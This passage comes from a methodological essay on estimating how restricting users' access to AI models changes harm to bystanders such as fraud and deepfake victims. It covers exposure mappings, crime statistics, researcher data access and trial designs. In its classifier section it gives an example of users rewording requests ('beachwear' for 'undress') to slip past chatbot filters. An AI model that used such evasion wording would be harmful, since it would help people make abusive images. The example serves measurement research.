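Suppose three users could harm a bystander, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If all three have access, her exposure is 1.0. Restricting the first user cuts it to 0.3, but restricting the other two only cuts it to 0.7. The rule that restricts one user therefore protects her better than the one that restricts two, and a study that only counted restricted users would rank them in the wrong order. Users who defend her can have negative weights, in which case restricting them raises her exposure.

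Using the mapping means assuming that

*Y*ⱼ(*a*) = *Y*ⱼ(*a*′) whenever *E*ⱼ(*a*) = *E*ⱼ(*a*′).

This helps only when the researcher combines bystanders, because Fiona's eight possible patterns still give eight different exposures. If restrictions are random, the outcomes of other women whose exposure is 0.3 show roughly what would happen to women like Fiona at 0.3, even though their exposure comes through entirely different users. The researcher can also fit a curve to the harm observed at the exposures that occurred and use it to estimate harm at those that did not.

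The curve need not be a straight line. If Ben has a weight of 0.6 and Carl 0.4, Dana gets four images at an exposure of 1.0, four at 0.6, three at 0.4 and none at 0. No straight line fits these image counts, whatever the weights, because Carl matters only when Ben has lost access. A curve that rises steeply and then levels off fits them exactly.

### Simplifying assumptions that the internet breaks

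Few researchers can estimate every link, so most assume that many of the weights are zero or very small.

Partial interference is the assumption that effects spread within communities but not between them, as in the 50 clusters of power plants. Researchers often also assume that only the share of people treated in a community matters, which gives everyone in it the same weight. For AI, a school might be a reasonable community if pupils make most of the fake images of their classmates. A city is a poor choice for fraud, because a fraudster can write to people anywhere. Partial interference also fails when outputs are shared across communities, since criminals in every city can buy the same phishing kit.

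Another option is to assume that only direct contacts matter. According to *Design of egocentric network-based studies to estimate causal effects under interference* (2023), this holds if influence takes time to travel through a network and researchers measure the outcome before it spreads beyond direct contacts. A new habit may take months to reach friends of friends, but a fake image can reach thousands of strangers in minutes, so researchers would have almost no time to measure the harm before it spread.

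O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2025), in *Local Interference*, defend a similar simplification for vaccines. They accept that someone vaccinated in London could fly to New York and affect people there, but argue that the vaccination status of a person's own household matters most. That is sensible for a virus because an infected person meets few people who live across an ocean. But online fraud may usually be long-distance, and a fraudster may never cheat anyone he has met.

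A weaker assumption is that anyone can affect anyone, but the effects become negligible at long distances. *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (2019) develops this idea and treats the direct-contacts assumption as a special case. The weaker assumption may suit harassment, because people who don't know a woman have less reason to target her. It fails for mass phishing if distance means steps in a social network, since a fraudster can message strangers as easily as friends. It could still hold if distance meant something else, such as how well the victim understands the fraudster's language.

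### What a wrong map does to the estimate

*Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* distinguishes between including the wrong people in the map of who affects whom and including the right people but combining them incorrectly. These errors can affect the resulting estimate very differently.

Suppose many bystanders are like Fiona, each with three users of her own, and each gets ten fake images a month multiplied by her exposure. A coin toss decides whether each user loses access. An analyst calculates every bystander's exposure from assumed weights and fits a straight line to the results. Restricting all three users would really prevent ten images per bystander, and restricting the first user alone would prevent seven. With a very large sample, the analyst would find:

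| Weights the analyst assumes | Images prevented by restricting all three | Images prevented by restricting the first user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (correct) | 10 | 7 |
| Equal weights for all three | 10 | 3.3 |
| Equal weights for all three and an unrelated fourth user | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 (reversed) | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Equal weights for the second and third users, first user left out | 3 | 0 |

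Equal weights give the right total because the errors for the three users cancel. Adding an irrelevant user also leaves the total unchanged, but makes the estimate less precise. Leaving out the most important user misses 70% of the effect, and confident but wrong weights cause almost as large an error. An analyst who knows little should therefore include too many users rather than too few and weight them equally, as long as the question is about restricting everyone. Equal weights don't help in choosing whom to restrict. The total is correct only if restrictions are random and harm adds up across users, and borrowed access breaks the second condition.

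Developers could easily leave some users out of the map that links users to bystanders. For example, a cautious company might enrol only 20% of its accounts in a trial and restrict half of those. *EARL* (Kurennoy, 2026) shows that when users' contributions add up, a standard method that drops the unenrolled accounts from the map finds only 20% of the effect of restricting everyone. The other 80% still affect bystanders and would also lose access under the full policy. Kurennoy's correction keeps the full map and gives links to enrolled users more weight to make up for the unenrolled ones. In simulations, its error was as little as one-sixth that of the best existing alternative. When very few accounts took part, however, the method that drops accounts was sometimes more accurate despite its bias, because its estimates varied less.

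*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (Sävje, 2021) shows that a standard estimator based on a wrong map can still measure something meaningful, the average outcome over all the patterns that the map treats as the same. If an analyst records only that one of Fiona's three users has lost access, her expected number of images is the average of 3, 8 and 9, or about 6.7. This is correct for a rule that picks one of the three users at random, but it is more than twice the true figure of 3 for a rule that targets the first user.

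Sävje also proves that such estimates become precise in large samples, even if the map has big errors, as long as different people's errors are largely unrelated. His example of a shared error is a vaccine trial so large that the random assignment decides whether the population reaches herd immunity. A phishing kit could cause a shared error in an AI experiment. If a programmer who could write one happens to keep access, harm rises for all bystanders at once, and adding more bystanders would not average this out because they all face the same kit.

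Researchers disagree about whether such estimates help policymakers. *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (2025) argues that comparisons between exposures are often "a very limited guide to policy choice", even when the mapping is correct. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) makes a similar objection to Sävje's proposal. A government can only restrict users, each of whom may be linked to thousands of bystanders, so any rule produces a mixture of exposures rather than, say, an exposure of 0.3 for every bystander. An analyst must work out that mixture to predict the rule's effect, which again requires a good map.

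Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* that an experiment's own data cannot confirm that a mapping is correct. Researchers therefore need outside knowledge to choose one. They can also report a range instead of a single figure. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) calculates such ranges for cases where the network is known but the way its effects combine is not.

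### When nobody knows the links

In *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) study ordinary experiments in which people affect one another in unknown ways. They find that if each person shares influences with only a small part of the sample, the usual comparison of treated and untreated people comes close to the average effect of a person's own treatment on that person, given the treatments others happened to get. However, the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow.

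This result helps researchers estimate how much work users lose when they lose access to a model. It does not cover bystanders, who receive no treatment of their own. It also excludes cases where a few people affect most of the others. Misuse of an AI model may be such a case, because a few accounts may cause much of it.

Sävje and colleagues show how badly comparing treated and untreated people can fail. Suppose everyone's outcome equals the total number of people treated, and an experiment treats exactly 500 of 1,000 people. Everyone's outcome is then 500, so the comparison gives an effect of zero. But treating one more person would raise that person's outcome by one, and treating everyone instead of no one would raise each outcome by 1,000. They also cite a proof that, under similarly weak assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the effect of treating everyone instead of no one, even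 if the researcher knows the network.

A researcher who knows only the boundaries of separate communities can still learn how a restriction affects bystanders. In the city fraud example, the researcher could measure the fall in losses without knowing which fraudster wrote to whom. Comparing many separate cities, each with a different share of users restricted at random, would show how average harm changes as the restriction widens, but not which users to target.

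### When some accounts are AI agents

Many online accounts now belong to AI agents, programs that can read and write messages without a person directing each step. Platforms often cannot tell which accounts these are. If the aim is to protect people, a count of accounts that received abusive messages will be too high, because some of those accounts belong to agents.

An average over all accounts can mislead when humans and bots respond differently. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) simulates a dating site with 100 humans and 100 bots, where some users see a story about a couple who met there. Seeing the story raised the humans' activity by 0.505 actions per round, out of a maximum of four, and lowered the bots' by 0.418. The average effect over all accounts was 0.043, so an analyst who did not separate humans from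 bots would conclude that the story did almost nothing.

The method starts with an estimated probability that each account is human, perhaps from a bot detector. It then forms groups with different shares of likely humans and different amounts of treatment, tracks each group's average activity over time, and uses the differences to predict how humans would respond if everyone were treated. It doesn't require identifying individual bots or having data on who interacts with whom. With a detector that misclassified about 2% of accounts, the method's average error was 0.037.

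However, the same language model played both the humans and the bots. Overman and colleagues instructed it to be optimistic as a human and cynical as a bot, so they built the opposite reactions into the test. Real agents might respond much more like people, and deceiving them may harm their owners. An agent that pays a fake invoice spends a person's money, so leaving the agent out of the count would miss a human victim.

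Unknown agents cause a different problem among the users who face restriction. One fraudster may run 100 agents on 100 accounts. If a rule restricts half of those accounts at random, the map shows 50 restricted users and 50 unrestricted ones, but they are all the same fraudster, who still has access through the other 50 accounts.

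## Measuring harm among people who do not use the model

A study of a restriction should count all harm of the chosen kind to non-users, whatever tool caused it. If it counts only harm caused with the restricted model, the restriction can appear to work even when users switch to another tool and cause the same harm.

Suppose 1,000 fake images of a city's residents appear each month, 600 from one model and 400 from other tools, including ordinary photo editing. The developer restricts the model, and many users switch to other tools. The next month, 100 images come from the model and 800 from other tools. A researcher who counts only the model's images finds a fall of 83%, but the total has fallen by only 10%.

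The narrow count also relies on someone knowing which tool the offender used, and victims seldom do. Sims, in the magazine *Security Matters*, reports that victims named AI as a factor in 193 reports in the 2024–25 financial year and 956 in 2025–26, according to Report Fraud, the police service that collects fraud reports in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The rise could mean that there was more AI fraud or that more victims suspected AI. The 956 reports are only about 0.3% of those the public makes to the service in a year, and nobody knows how many of the other victims answered a message that a model had written.

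Counting all harm can hide a restriction's effect, because the total includes harm that has nothing to do with AI. In *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics estimates that offender and victim had no contact in 79% of frauds. Many of these involve stolen card details, and a model that writes persuasive messages probably adds little to them. If a restriction prevented a tenth of the frauds that did involve contact, total fraud would fall by only about 2%, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

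The researcher can reduce this problem by counting a narrower kind of harm, such as frauds that began with a call or a message, without specifying the tool used. When someone knows which tool was used, recording it is still useful as evidence of how many users switched.

The count must also reach people who have never used the model, so a developer can't rely on a survey of its own customers.

### What each source can count

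| Source | Whom it reaches | What it misses | Speed | Link to a place or community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | A random sample of the public, including people who never reported the crime | Businesses, most children, and harm the victim doesn't know about | Slow, often a year or more | Usually too few victims for local figures |
| Police and complaint records | People and organisations that report | Most fraud and hacking | Weeks to months | Good, if the record includes the victim's address |
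| Incident databases | Cases that attract news coverage | Ordinary cases | Days | Poor |
| Samples of public posts | Anyone depicted or targeted in public, even without knowing it | Private messages and deleted posts | Days | The platform is clear, but the victim's location seldom is |
| Developers' logs | Anyone a user targets with that model | Other tools, and whether harm followed | Immediate | Rough location of the user, seldom of the victim |

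The best data are on fraud. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), ONS estimates from a large household survey that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The public reported 348,944 to Report Fraud, about one for every 13 estimated. The ratio is almost the same for computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, with 62,241 reports and 817,000 estimated incidents. These ratios are only rough reporting rates, because the survey and the reports cover different populations.

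A constant undercount would have little effect on estimates of change. If victims always reported one fraud in 13, a 20% fall in fraud would still appear as a 20% fall in reports. But the two sources can move in opposite directions, as they did in the ONS figures for the year to March 2025.

| | Change in survey estimate | Change in reports from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | +31% | −4% |
| Computer misuse | −32% | +36% |

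The periods don't match exactly, because the survey covers the 12 months before each interview, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. ONS trusts the survey for trends because changes in reporting don't affect it. Anyone who evaluated a restriction using only the reports could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The survey covers too long a period to show the effect of an event as short as the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figures that ONS published in October 2026, for example, cover crimes committed between July 2024 and May 2026. A researcher could commission a survey that asks only about the past month, but few respondents would have anything to report.

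Intrusions are harder to count because the most important targets are organisations, and the household survey leaves out businesses and public bodies, including hospitals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* names coverage of businesses as one of the main strengths of the reports. In a separate government survey, 19% of businesses and 14% of charities had suffered at least one cybercrime in the past year. Those figures count victims, not attacks, so a firm that suffered one intrusion counts the same as a firm that suffered 50. For some questions, it may be better to count the effects on bystanders instead of the intrusions themselves. A hospital can count the appointments it cancelled when its network went down, even if it never learns who attacked it or with what.

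Image abuse has the weakest official data. In the year to March 2026, an estimated 2.1% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced sexual victimisation. The ONS figure covers rape, indecent exposure and unwanted touching as well as the sharing of intimate images, so a large rise or fall in the number of fake images might barely change it. The survey questions are new, so the figure can't be compared with earlier years, and the survey excludes children under 16.

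Incident databases can't measure the scale of harm to non-users because they count each incident once, whatever its size. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* is a single entry covering about three million images, and an entry about one fake picture at one school would count equally. Most researchers therefore sample public posts, which is also the only one of these methods that can find many people who don't know they are victims.

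### Errors that a restriction creates

An error that stays the same before and after a restriction mostly cancels out when the two periods are compared. Errors that change because of the restriction are much worse, since a comparison city or platform doesn't remove them either.

A restriction may push users from public to private channels. Anyone can count the images people request from Grok in public replies on X, but not those they make with an app and share in a closed group. If users switch, the public count falls even if they make as many images as before. The apps are easy to find. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, notes that tools for undressing people in photographs circulate on Telegram and Discord as well as on the largest platforms. To detect this shift, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on where the image appeared. One option is a survey that asks pupils whether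 they have seen a fake image of anyone at their school, which also catches some cases the victim doesn't know about.

Publicity about a restriction can make harm appear to rise when it has fallen. Victims may learn from the news what the crime is called and how to report it, so more of them do. Suppose true cases fall from 1,000 to 800 while the share that victims report rises from 8% to 12%. Reports then rise from 80 to 96, so a 20% fall in harm looks like a 20% increase. If researchers survey victims in each period about whether they reported the crime, they can divide the number of reports by the reporting rate to get the true totals of 1,000 and 800.

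Changes in how officials record crime can cause similar jumps. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified for police forces when a violent theft from a shop counts as robbery, and recorded robberies of businesses then rose by 67% in a year. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, and ONS left recorded fraud and cybercrime out of one bulletin while the police aligned the old data with the new. Anyone using Report Fraud data to study a restriction from early 2026 would have to separate the effect of the restriction from that of the new system.

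#### When the classifier's accuracy changes

Because there are millions of posts to review, researchers usually rely mainly on a classifier, a program that flags posts likely to contain the harm. After a restriction, users often change their wording to get past filters. Someone who used to ask a chatbot to "undress" a woman may now ask for "beachwear", a word that also appears in many harmless requests. These changes in wording alter the accuracy of the same classifier.

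Suppose a detection tool flags 2,643 posts in the month before a restriction and 2,643 in the month after. Researchers check a random sample of the flagged posts by hand and find that 58% of the flags were correct before the restriction and 45% after. True cases among the flagged posts therefore fell by 22%, from about 1,533 to 1,189, even though the unchanged number of flags suggests no effect.

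Sampling adds further uncertainty. If the researchers check 400 flagged posts from each month, the estimated fall of 344 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 160 to 525. They should mix the posts from the two months and hide the dates, because a checker who expects the restriction to work may judge the later posts more leniently.

Checking only the flagged posts is not enough, because new wording can also lead the classifier to miss more real cases. The full correction is

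true cases = (flagged posts × share that are right) + (unflagged posts × share that are real cases).

Suppose each month had 100,000 posts, and a second hand-checked sample shows that 1% of the unflagged posts were real cases before the restriction and 1.5% were after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 2,643 | 2,643 |
| Share of flags that are right | 58% | 45% |
| True cases among flagged posts | 1,533 | 1,189 |
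| Unflagged posts | 97,357 | 97,357 |
| Share that are real cases | 1% | 1.5% |
| True cases among unflagged posts | 974 | 1,460 |
| All true cases | 2,507 | 2,649 |

The apparent drop of 22% is now a rise of 6%. Small errors in the missed share can change the result substantially because it applies to so many posts, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain only 10 or 15 real cases. Checking a larger share of the posts that the classifier almost flagged, where most of the missed cases probably are, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling is more efficient.

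### Severity, repeat victims and hidden harm

Counting frauds gives a £20 loss the same weight as the loss of someone's savings. Among frauds that involved a loss, the ONS estimates that 70% cost the victim less than £250 and 1% cost £10,000 or more. Victims got all their money back in 70% of cases, although a bank that refunds a customer is then a victim too.

Losses in fraud reports that mentioned AI averaged about £10,000 in 2025–26. People may report only large losses, so this doesn't prove that AI frauds are unusually costly. But if AI helps mainly with elaborate investment or romance scams, a restriction could prevent a large share of the money lost while hardly changing the number of frauds. A study should report both the number of frauds and the total money lost, even though a few huge losses can make the total jump from month to month.

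Fraud also harms people and businesses that are never defrauded, because they spend money to protect themselves. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* estimates the annual cost of fraud in England and Wales at £14.4 billion, including this spending. If a restriction lets a company spend less on checking invoices, that saving will not appear in a count of victims.

Sources can disagree about repeated abuse of the same person because they count different things. Suppose a man posts 40 fake images of his former girlfriend in one month, and only 10 the next because he has lost access to a model. A sample of posts would show a 75% fall. A survey that asks whether anyone has made such images of her would show no change, and police may record one harassment offence for the whole campaign, since the offence requires at least two incidents. The number of images, the number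 of people depicted and the number of images per person are all worth reporting.

Many victims never find out. In 28% of the hacking incidents in the survey, the offender got the victim's details from an organisation's customer database, and a customer may learn of such a breach only if the organisation tells her. The survey estimate can therefore rise when companies disclose more breaches, even if hacking has not increased. For fake images, the researcher has to decide whether an image harms a woman who never learns of it. Counting it seems right, since her classmates or colleagues may have seen it and treat her differently, but then a victim survey can't be the main source.

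### Getting the data from platforms

Social media companies hold much of the evidence on image abuse, and outsiders have lost several ways to see it. X has ended free access for academics, and Meta has closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will now be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work.

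The main legal route is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two kinds of request. Researchers ask the company directly for public data, such as posts. For data that the company keeps private, a national regulator must first vet them. That regulator is usually Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

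Either way, the research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists illegal content and gender-based violence among these risks, so sexual deepfakes should qualify easily. In June 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked X for public data to help detect undressing tools. X replied that the group hadn't shown a connection to any systemic risk. Marsh, who works at AlgorithmWatch, says X had sent the same text to many other applicants. Apple and Google gave the group data from their app stores with little trouble.

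In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access to data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give a research group data for a study of the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problem and gave it six months. By then a German tracking project had received volunteers' reports on the results of 46 applications. Platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, and X accounted for 11 of the rejections, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a repost of a WIRED story.

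Private data is harder to get. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's application for TikTok data on paid political content, including posts that users had reported. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. They blame themselves for much of the rejection and advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers from the start.

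Regulators had received 49 such applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference in mid-September that regulators had approved none. There may have been one exception, because *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) had reported twelve days earlier that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google.

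Even approved researchers can't see every post. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% became inaccessible within weeks, often because they broke the platform's rules. Posts that break the rules are the most important ones for a study of harm. If a platform starts to delete fake images faster when a restriction begins, a researcher who searches a month later will find fewer of them, even if users posted as many as before.

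Chatbots are only now coming under these rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the resulting duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that researchers could then request data to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, but it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers beyond the search function.

Goanta and Iamnitchi waited almost four months before their request was refused, while the June 2026 shutdown lasted less than three weeks. To study a restriction that short, researchers need to start collecting posts and surveying victims before it is announced.

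## Randomised designs

Estimating a restriction's effect requires a comparison, even if harm is counted perfectly, and random assignment provides the most reliable one. If users are randomly assigned to keep or lose access, any difference between the two groups must be due to the restriction or to chance. Most trials randomise each user separately, which works for measuring what users lose but not what bystanders gain.

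### Randomising users one by one

In the city fraud example, such a trial missed the fall in fraud because both groups faced the same fraudsters. Recruiting bystanders wouldn't have helped, because every resident already lived under the rule.

LinkedIn has the same problem when it tests how changes to its feed affect creators, the people who post. It shows the new version to only some viewers, and creators get likes and comments from viewers of both versions, so no creator experiences only one. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn groups viewers so that most of a creator's audience gets the same version. Under an earlier method, about 30% of creators' connections, weighted by past interaction, were still with viewers who got the other version.

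Dropping the creators with the most mixed audiences, about 85% of the 2.2 million, lowered the share on the wrong side only from 30.0% to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers were still interacting with the creators who remained. Su and Yan instead remove a few of the worst creators at a time and regroup all the viewers after each round, which brings the share below 10%. The remaining creators aren't typical, so the results need reweighting.

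An analyst studying AI misuse might likewise want to drop the bystanders whom both restricted and unrestricted users can reach. LinkedIn's experience suggests that this could discard most of the sample and do little to isolate the rest. LinkedIn also knows who saw whose posts, but nobody has a comparable record of who targeted whom for fraud.

### Restricting whole communities

A cluster trial randomises communities instead of individuals. The researcher divides the population into towns, schools or language communities, picks some at random, restricts every user in them, and compares harm among bystanders there with harm among bystanders in the other communities. The difference estimates the effect of restricting everyone in a community instead of no one. Felton recommends such trials for changes that alter a whole social environment, and gives widespread access to generative AI as an example.

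The main threat to a trial that randomises communities is harm that crosses their boundaries, as in the two-city example. A trial on fake images in schools is therefore more promising than one on fraud in towns, because fraud is more likely to harm people outside the community where it originates.

Non-compliance also reduces the difference in access between the trial's groups. Felton cites a cluster trial that encouraged people to deactivate social media, in which only about 33% of cluster members outside the main sample complied. A developer can enforce a restriction rather than encourage it, but users can still borrow accounts or disguise their location, so the trial measures the effect of the restriction as enforced, including any workarounds.

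A cluster trial needs many communities, because even a town of a million people counts as roughly one observation. Since each community has either full access or none, the trial can't measure the effect of restricting half of a community's users.

### Randomising coverage, then users

A two-stage trial adds intermediate levels of restriction. The researcher first randomly assigns each community the share of its users who will lose access, such as 0, 50% or 100%, and then randomly selects those users. Hudgens and Halloran used this design to define vaccine effects.

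Bystanders are not part of the second draw, but it matters for estimating harm to them because it makes the restricted half of a community's users representative of all its users. If the developer instead restricted the half it trusted least, the trial would measure the effect of screening, which can also be a good design. Halloran points out that the rule within communities need not be random, so a researcher could randomise towns to vetting or open access and let the developer vet users in the vetting towns as it normally would.

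#### Sixty communities

Here is an invented trial with 60 communities, 20 at each coverage level.

| Coverage | Communities | Mean harm per 1,000 bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 20 | 6.1 |

Communities with the same coverage still differ from one another, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cases per 1,000. The standard error of a difference between two levels is therefore

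2.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.79,

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times that, or about 1.55.

| Comparison | Estimated cases prevented per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 50% | 2.6 | 1.05 to 4.15 |
| From 50% to 100% | 1.3 | −0.25 to 2.85 |
| From 0% to 100% | 3.9 | 2.35 to 5.45 |
| First step minus second step | 1.3 | −1.4 to 4.0 |

Restricting half the users reduced harm, and so did restricting all of them. It is uncertain whether extending the restriction from half to all reduced harm further, because the interval for that step includes zero. The data do not show that the extension had no effect, since they are also compatible with it preventing 2.85 cases per 1,000, which is more than the estimate for restricting the first half.

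The trial also does not establish that the added benefit shrinks as coverage rises. The first step has a clear effect and the second does not, but the last row shows that the difference between them is imprecisely estimated. The mean at 50% coverage enters both steps, so an error in it makes one step look larger and the other smaller. An official deciding whether to extend the rule from half the users to all of them needs data from more communities at those two levels.

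These conclusions hold only for harm inside the 60 communities. If restricted offenders moved to the unrestricted towns, they raised the figure of 10.0 for those towns and so inflated the first step.

#### The price of a middle level

If the researcher had put 30 communities at 0% and 30 at 100%, the estimate of 3.9 would have had an interval of about 2.6 to 5.2. The interval above is wider because the 20 communities at 50% add nothing to the comparison between 0% and 100%. Varying coverage lets a researcher learn how spillovers change with coverage, but it makes the comparison between treated and untreated communities less precise. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) prove in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* that this trade-off is general.

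A government considering a slight extension of the restriction doesn't need to test extreme levels. Viviano and Rudder (2023), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, vary the probability of treatment between paired large communities to estimate the effect of a marginal change. One town might restrict 45% of users and its partner 55%. For bystanders like Erin, with the four possible offenders described earlier, the extra restriction would prevent about 0.65 images a month. Such a small difference is hard to detect, but no community has to adopt an extreme policy.

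The coverage a researcher assigns can differ from the coverage bystanders face. Baird and colleagues give the example of a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of those, so true coverage was 20%. Similarly, a developer that has 40% of a town's AI users as customers and restricts half of them has restricted a fifth of the town's users. If the developer's market share is the same everywhere, the researcher can rescale the result. If the share varies with something that also affects crime, such as income, Baird and colleagues recommend using assigned coverage as an instrument, which means relying only on the differences in true coverage that the lottery created.

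The best mix of coverage levels also changes when effects spread between communities. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) finds that the best design in that case may be neither all-or-nothing coverage in each community nor the same coverage in all of them.

#### Trials with few communities

Intervals like those above rely on a large-sample approximation, which can be poor with only a few communities at each level. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) instead describes tests based on the lottery that assigned the levels. To compare 0% with 50%, an analyst shuffles those two labels among the communities that had either, recalculates the difference each time, and counts how often a shuffle gives a difference at least as large as the real one. With three communities at each level, there are only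 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05.

Liu and colleagues must ensure that a shuffle never turns an untreated person into a treated one, because the hypothesis doesn't determine what her outcome would then be. This problem doesn't arise for bystanders, who have no treatment of their own. A small p-value is evidence that coverage changed harm for at least one bystander. It doesn't establish that average harm changed, and it could also arise because effects crossed community boundaries.

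They applied their tests to a cash-transfer trial in Malawi that offered money to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas. None of the tests on girls who were not offered money rejected its null hypothesis at the 5% level. With so few areas in each group, this is weak evidence that the payments had no effect on these girls.

Two-stage trials are common in development economics. A recent trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, randomised villages to a "dosage" (the share of households offered the intervention) and then randomised households within each village. Vaccine researchers use the design less, and *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* calls such trials "rarely conducted or justified". Restricting half of a chatbot's users, when nobody knows whether the restriction helps, is easier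 to defend than giving a proven vaccine to only half a village.

### Rolling a restriction out in stages

Technology companies usually release a new feature in stages, mainly to catch faults early. Each stage gives the feature to a larger share of users, and those who already have it keep it. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, call the practice nearly universal and cite LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year and released each one this way. A typical rollout has five stages or fewer.

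A developer could restrict 25% of users in the first month, 50% in the second, and so on. This exposes the same bystanders to several levels of coverage, which a single-stage trial can't do. But the estimated effect of the restriction would also include the effects of anything else that changed over those months. If banks' better checks were already reducing fraud by 0.3 cases per 1,000 each month, the estimate from a four-month roll-out would be too high by 1.2 cases per 1,000.

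Randomising the order in which towns start the restriction helps separate its effect from other changes over time, such as improvements in banks' checks. In any month, the researcher compares towns that already have the restriction with towns still waiting for it, and banks' checks improve in both groups. The comparison ends when the last town starts, because no unrestricted towns remain. It also combines towns in their first month of restriction with towns in their fourth, and the effect may differ between them if offenders take time to find a substitute for the model.

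Boyarsky and colleagues use staged roll-outs to choose between rival maps of who affects whom. Suppose one map links users to bystanders by territory and another by language. An analyst fits a statistical model with each map to all the stages but one, predicts harm in the omitted stage, repeats this for every stage, and keeps the map with the smaller average error. The method worked well in simulations, but it can only rank the maps the analyst thought of, and all of them may be wrong.

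### Switching access on and off

A switchback experiment alternates between two policies in the same place. For example, a town might lose access to image editing in randomly chosen weeks and keep it in the others. Because each town is compared with itself, lasting differences between towns don't affect the comparison.

Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, developed a switchback design for online shops, where randomly charging customers different prices could amount to price discrimination. They switch products instead of customers between the old and new policies, and they balance the schedule so that the same fraction of products has the new policy at any time and every product has it equally often. In their simulations and real sales data, balancing made the estimates considerably more precise. A study of AI access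 could switch towns instead of products, provided that a restriction in one town doesn't affect the others.

The main difficulty is carryover, in which last week's policy affects this week's harm. Missault and colleagues handle it by using only periods in which the policy has been constant long enough for the effects of earlier policies to have ended. If effects last up to two weeks and a coin toss sets each week's policy, a week is usable when it and the two before it had the same policy. That happens a quarter of the time, so a year yields about a dozen usable weeks. If effects last eight weeks, only one week in 256 is usable, so the researcher has to switch policies far less often.

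Many effects of AI access, such as a finished phishing kit or an installed open-weight model, last much longer than that. The method also assumes that future policy doesn't affect present harm. A fraudster who knows he will lose access on Monday can generate a month's messages on Sunday. Switchbacks are therefore much better suited to studying impulsive, short-lived misuse, such as asking a chatbot for a fake picture after an argument, than to studying organised crime.

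### Using chance differences in exposure

A researcher with good data on which users could harm which bystanders can randomise individual users. By chance, the restriction will cover most of the users who could harm one bystander and few of those who could harm another. A bipartite experiment compares bystanders with different levels of exposure, instead of comparing restricted with unrestricted users.

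The raw averages can mislead, because some bystanders are more likely than others to have a given exposure. Suppose 800 women have one possible offender each, another 800 have three each, and a coin toss decides each offender's access. Half of the first group but only an eighth of the second will be fully protected, meaning that every one of their possible offenders is restricted. If fully protected women still suffer one fake image a month in the first group and three in the second, all made with other tools, the 500 fully protected women will average 1.4 images a month, whereas the average would be 2 if all 1,600 women were fully protected.

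Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, correct for this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the exposure that produced it:

μ̂(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ 1[*E*ⱼ = *d*] × *Y*ⱼ ÷ πⱼ(*d*).

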